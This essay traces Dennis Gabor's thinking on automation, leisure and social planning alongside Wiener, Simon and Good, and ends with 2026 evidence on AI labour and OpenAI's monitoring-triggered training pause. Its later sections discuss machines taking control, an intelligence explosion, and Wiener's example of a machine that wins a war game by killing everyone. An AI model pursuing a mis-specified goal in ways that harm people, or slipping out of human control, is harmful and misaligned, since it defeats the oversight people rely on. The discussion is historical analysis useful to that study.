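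Even an honest test would mark many harmless people as dangerous, because dangerous people are rare. Gabor told Oltmans that 5% of people, at the bottom of the intellectual scale, endanger the world through crime. Suppose he was right, and that an EQ test correctly classified 90% of both dangerous and harmless people, which would be remarkably good. Among 1,000 people, it would identify 45 of the 50 dangerous ones, but it would also mark 95 of the 950 harmless ones as dangerous. About two-thirds of the people it marked would therefore be harmless, and Gabor wanted to act on potential trouble, before anyone had done anything wrong.

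The Kirkus reviewer objected to the whole programme as well as the test. The reviewer called Gabor's view of human nature naive, narrowly Anglo-American and completely ignorant of anthropology, and his plan to run a post-industrial society on nineteenth-century morals both elitist and improbable. The charge of elitism is fair. Gabor does not answer either reviewer by name in his interview with Oltmans, but he says there that, unlike other futurologists, he is shamelessly normative, and that he believes in drawing up instructions and giving them to men of action. He would probably have accepted the description "social engineering" and denied that it was an insult.

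### The evidence of 2026

People are asking Gabor's question again. In *If Elon Musk is right and AI makes jobs extinct*, Robertson (August 2026) asked what people would do with their free time if Musk was right that within ten years machines would do every job, mental or physical, much better than any human.

The Remote Labor Index is one measure of how close machines are to this. Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5%. Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is very fast progress in work that people do for a living, and it makes Gabor's expectations about mental work look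 much more reasonable than they did in 1990. However, the index only measures what machines can do on separate projects, so it doesn't show how many freelancers have lost work.

Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but the timing alone does not prove that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

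Neither source tests what Gabor said about boredom. The index doesn't cover how people live, and the call centre workers who took worse-paid jobs had the opposite of security without effort. Their situation is closer to what Wiener feared. To test Gabor's claim, researchers would have to follow people with a comfortable, permanent income and no need to work, and compare them over many years with similar people who still had jobs.

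## Who would control the machines

In his plans for schools, new jobs and character tests, Gabor assumes that people can still decide where their society goes. "We are still the masters of our fate", he wrote in *Inventing the Future*, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Invent the Future*. He worried about how people would use that control, but hardly worried that they would lose it to a machine.

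### Where Gabor saw the danger

Part of the danger was misuse. In his Nobel banquet speech, Gabor said that two great armies could now annihilate each other in seconds, with explosives a million times stronger than dynamite. He said science had made the world better but not safer. He thought two world wars and modern psychology had left people even more distrustful of human nature than Alfred Nobel had been. He mentioned computers only once in the speech, in a list of modern achievements that also included jet planes and medical science.

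He also thought that people went on building things out of habit. The New York Review of Books quotes his phrases "compulsive innovation" and "growth addiction". In *Innovations*, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Dennis Gabor Quotes*, he wrote that the most urgent problem for technology had changed from satisfying basic needs to "the reparation of the evils and damages by technology of yesterday".

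According to *Gabor, Dennis*, Gabor admitted that he lived for the compulsion to invent, and he had no wish to stop. He told Oltmans that he wanted to mobilise all of science and technology for inventions that might be of no use yet but that people would need later, above all to replace oil and coal with atomic energy. So he objected to what people were building and why, but not to building itself. This leaves a puzzle, because people who innovate compulsively do not fully control their fate. Gabor must have thought that they could break the habit.

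Wiener took a similar view in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report. He said that nobody could undo the knowledge of how to automate, but that people had held back an advance more than once and did not have to use a new weapon as soon as they had it.

Gabor does not describe a machine that has its own aims or resists the people running it in his banquet speech, his interview with Oltmans or the quoted passages of his books. If he discussed one elsewhere, it was most likely in his 1967 lecture "The Dangers of Automatism" or a 1971 paper, "Cybernetics and the Future of Our Industrial Civilization".

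### Choosing a future

In the same passage from *Inventing the Future*, Gabor called the range of possible futures a "probability space", which people can map but not predict. He thought it was already incomparably larger than before the industrial revolution, "for good or for evil". He wrote that "futures can be invented", meaning that people can still decide which future they want and then create the devices and institutions that make it more likely.

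But inventors rarely know what other people will do with a successful invention, so deciding to build something doesn't let them choose the future it leads to. Gabor could hardly have denied this, since he held that inventions make both better and worse outcomes possible. If anything, this uncertainty makes his institutions more important, because they can respond after an invention has turned out badly.

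The institutions Gabor had in mind were meant to restrain people. In the banquet speech, he described them as protecting civilisation from the "fighting animal in man" and keeping the peace within and between countries. He wanted the most talented people of the next generation to make this their first priority. Europhysics News (1972) reported that he was also excited about international citizenship and the training of peace specialists.

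Gabor was less clear about who should choose. According to the summary of his book in the *Management Decision* article, the task falls to humanists, poets and writers. When he talked to Oltmans, he gave the leading part to scientists and industrialists, and hoped that politicians would listen to them. He had some sympathy for politicians, who he thought were constrained by having to please voters who were usually their intellectual inferiors. He said that a Labour government had passed progressive laws on homosexuality, abortion and the death penalty against the wishes of most people, and that at least 80% of the public had wanted to keep the death penalty. He also said that Britain would not have entered the European Common Market if the public had voted on it. In 1975 the public voted by about two to one to stay in, which does not support his claim, although staying in is a different question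 from joining.

Gabor feared that industrial disputes would cause a crisis so severe that most people would demand a strong government, which he called another name for dictatorship. He had seen this happen in Germany. His own programme would take away the stock market's freedom to bankrupt the country and the unions' freedom to hold it hostage. Entrepreneurs would keep the freedom to innovate and writers the freedom to speak, and he doubted that the writers' freedom could survive without the entrepreneurs'. His example was the Soviet Union, where Alexander Solzhenitsyn could not publish. This is a familiar kind of liberalism, in which elected leaders follow expert advice before public opinion supports it, and it works badly when the experts are wrong.

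### Steering by computer model

The experts Gabor trusted most worked with computers. Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had developed a way of simulating large companies and cities, and with the Club of Rome's sponsorship he applied it to the whole world. According to Science for the People's *The Limits to Capitalist Growth*, the Volkswagen Foundation then paid for a larger study under Forrester's associate Dennis Meadows, which became *The Limits to Growth*. Kritika's *The Limits to Growth*, a later and hostile account, calls Forrester's original program hasty and brief.

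The method, system dynamics, treats the world as a set of stocks, such as people, factories and oil, that change through flows. At each step in time the computer calculates

new stock = old stock + (inflow − outflow) × length of step

The flows depend on the stocks, which creates feedback. A larger population has more children, for example, but it also uses up farmland faster, and hunger may then raise the death rate. The modeller runs the program, changes a policy and runs it again to compare the results.

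Gabor told Oltmans that this was an important new science because it used numbers to describe complicated systems that people could previously discuss only in words, and very imperfectly. He thought the ingenuity behind the Apollo moon programme could also go into social projects, but that scientists would first have to speak with one voice. They did not yet agree about Forrester's and Meadows's results.

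Maddox reports that *The Mature Society* presents these computer models as the techniques a stable society must use to stay stable. Gabor wanted a dynamic stability, in which people understand what is happening and adjust when society drifts off course. Maddox liked that idea but thought Gabor had then fallen for "mindless computer modelling", perhaps because of his background in control engineering.

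His main objection was that a model is no better than its assumptions. A small example shows how much they can matter. Suppose a country has enough of some metal to last L years at today's rate of use, and that use grows by a fraction g each year. With continuous growth, the metal lasts

T = ln(1 + gL)/g

If L is 250 years, the metal lasts 250 years with no growth, about 90 years with 2% growth and about 60 with 4% growth. If miners then find as much metal again, it lasts 76 years at 4% growth instead of 60. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't predict the growth rate.

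A modeller can reply that this is the reason for running the program many times. But Maddox also objected that even with a good model, people must always choose among several courses, and that the future is likely to differ from the present "in ways that are quite unimaginable". He accepted that models would help to manage society some decades later, once people could trust them.

Gabor had made almost the same point about an unimaginable future in 1963, when he wrote that no conceivable computer could predict the future. His support for the models is consistent with that view only if the models map possibilities and people keep correcting their course. A ship's steering engine works this way, but it detects errors at once. A change in the birth rate takes about twenty years to affect the number of workers, so a government that waits for results before correcting its policy may repeat the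 same mistake throughout that time. With delays that long, the government needs a forecast, and Maddox's objection applies in full. Agreement among scientists would not help much, since they can all agree on a wrong assumption.

### Simon's forecast

Gabor's models were only advisory. Herbert Simon, an American economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, expected machines to be able to make the decisions too. In a 1957 lecture he wrote with his colleague Allen Newell, he said there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He expected that "in a visible future" they would handle the full range of problems that the human mind had tackled. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes the passage.

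Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Writers disagree about where it comes from. *This week in The History of AI* traces it to his book *The New Science of Management Decision*, while AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* traces it to *The Shape of Automation*, from 1965. His 1960 essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" is a firmer source, because Langlois (2002) quotes it with page numbers in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. In it, Simon predicted that in "much less than twenty-five years" it would be technically possible to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". His deadline therefore fell well before 1985, and even in 1985 no machine came close. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, had already warned that it was easy to make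 sweeping projections from the early programs and that a colossal job remained.

Simon argued that people would still have work because of comparative advantage, the principle that each worker or machine should do what it is relatively best at. In his example, computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. An hour of computer time saves 1,000 hours of bookkeeping or 100 hours of dictation. A firm with limited computer time will therefore use it for bookkeeping and hire more stenographers, even though the computer is faster at both jobs.

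This is a serious argument against Gabor's idea of an idle majority, but it depends on computer time being scarce, and the tasks left to people might not pay a living wage. Wiener told U.S. News & World Report that a man could no longer produce enough physical energy to buy his own food. People can still turn a crank, but hardly anyone will pay them to, and the same could happen to dictation.

Simon also disagreed with Gabor about which work would be left. He thought machines would match the brain's problem-solving within about a decade, but that the eyes, hands and legs would be much harder to replace. If he was right, the last human jobs would include many ordinary physical ones, whereas Gabor's argument depends on those jobs requiring rare ability.

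Gabor and Simon agreed that machines would take over a great deal of mental work within about a generation. Gabor did not discuss Simon's stronger claim, that machines could take over all of it. According to *Machines vs Humans* (2019), Simon predicted in 1958 that computers would force people to ask what their role was in a world where machines were cleverer and faster than they were, a question Gabor also raised.

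### Wiener's warning about goals

A machine that makes decisions needs a goal. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener used W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw" to explain the risk of specifying that goal badly. A father wishes on a magic paw for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from the factory where his son works tells the family that the son has died in an accident there and offers them £200. Wiener expected learning machines to follow instructions just as literally. If an army sets one to win a war game and does not specify that its own side must survive, the machine may find a way to win that kills everyone.

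People usually avoid such disasters by seeing how an intermediate step has turned out, deciding that they don't like it and turning back. When the whole feedback loop is inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, a mistake in the goal goes uncorrected. Wiener said that he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over before it hit a tree. He thought fail-safe devices were useful but insufficient, because engineers can design them only against dangers they already understand.

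In the 1964 interview he put much of the blame on people who were too lazy or cowardly to decide for themselves. He called it foolish to build a machine to signal when to start a nuclear war. He thought people needed systems for working out what would happen if they pushed the button in various circumstances, and when not to push it. This is close to how Gabor wanted to use world models.

Gabor's own learning machine had a goal of the kind Wiener described. If the engineers had trained it with a target recording that still contained a hum, it would have learned to keep the hum. But they could have heard the hum and retrained the machine, so the mistake would have done little harm.

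Gabor did not discuss what would happen if a more powerful machine had a badly chosen goal. He came closest to the problem in writing about societies. Maddox credited him with refusing to define stability by gross national product or any other over-simple statistic, and "growth addiction" is a good name for a country's pursuit of such a number for its own sake. Gabor's and Wiener's other worries overlapped a good deal. Wiener called overpopulation by far the most serious danger facing mankind, and he expected purposelessness to become a serious problem wherever hunger had ended.

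### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British mathematician I. J. Good went further than Wiener or Simon. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined such a machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people could, and Good expected this process to repeat, producing an "intelligence explosion".

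The first step follows from the definition, but the explosion also requires that the improvements not shrink too quickly, and the definition leaves open whether they will. Suppose that the first machine has an ability of 100 on some scale and that each machine designs a successor. If the improvements are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, each half the one before, ability never goes above 120.

Good had already made the argument in 1959, the year of Gabor's inaugural lecture, in a report that Stafforini quotes in *Irving John Good*. He wrote that people would no longer need to work, and that the result could be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing would be to "give them the aim of serving human beings". Wiener's story shows how hard that could be, since somebody has to specify what serving human beings means.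 The mathematician Alan Turing had raised the possibility of machines taking control even earlier, in 1951. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes him in *AI Risk & Opportunity* as saying that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people and that people should expect them to take control "at some stage".

So the idea was already known in Britain when Gabor began writing about the future. He agreed with Good that machines would end the need for most people to work, but he did not discuss machines that design better machines. He never said that machines could not invent, although his remark that invention is not deductive may look like a rejection of the idea. The international citizenship and peace specialists he proposed might help countries agree not to build a dangerous machine, but they would be little use against one that somebody had already built and given the wrong aim.

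Control became a practical problem for OpenAI in 2026, and in August the company said it had paused some of its training for two weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), its new monitoring tools are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the run at once. This rule is a version of the handle Wiener wanted in his car. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were both taking measures such as slowing some releases, but that "neither is stopping".
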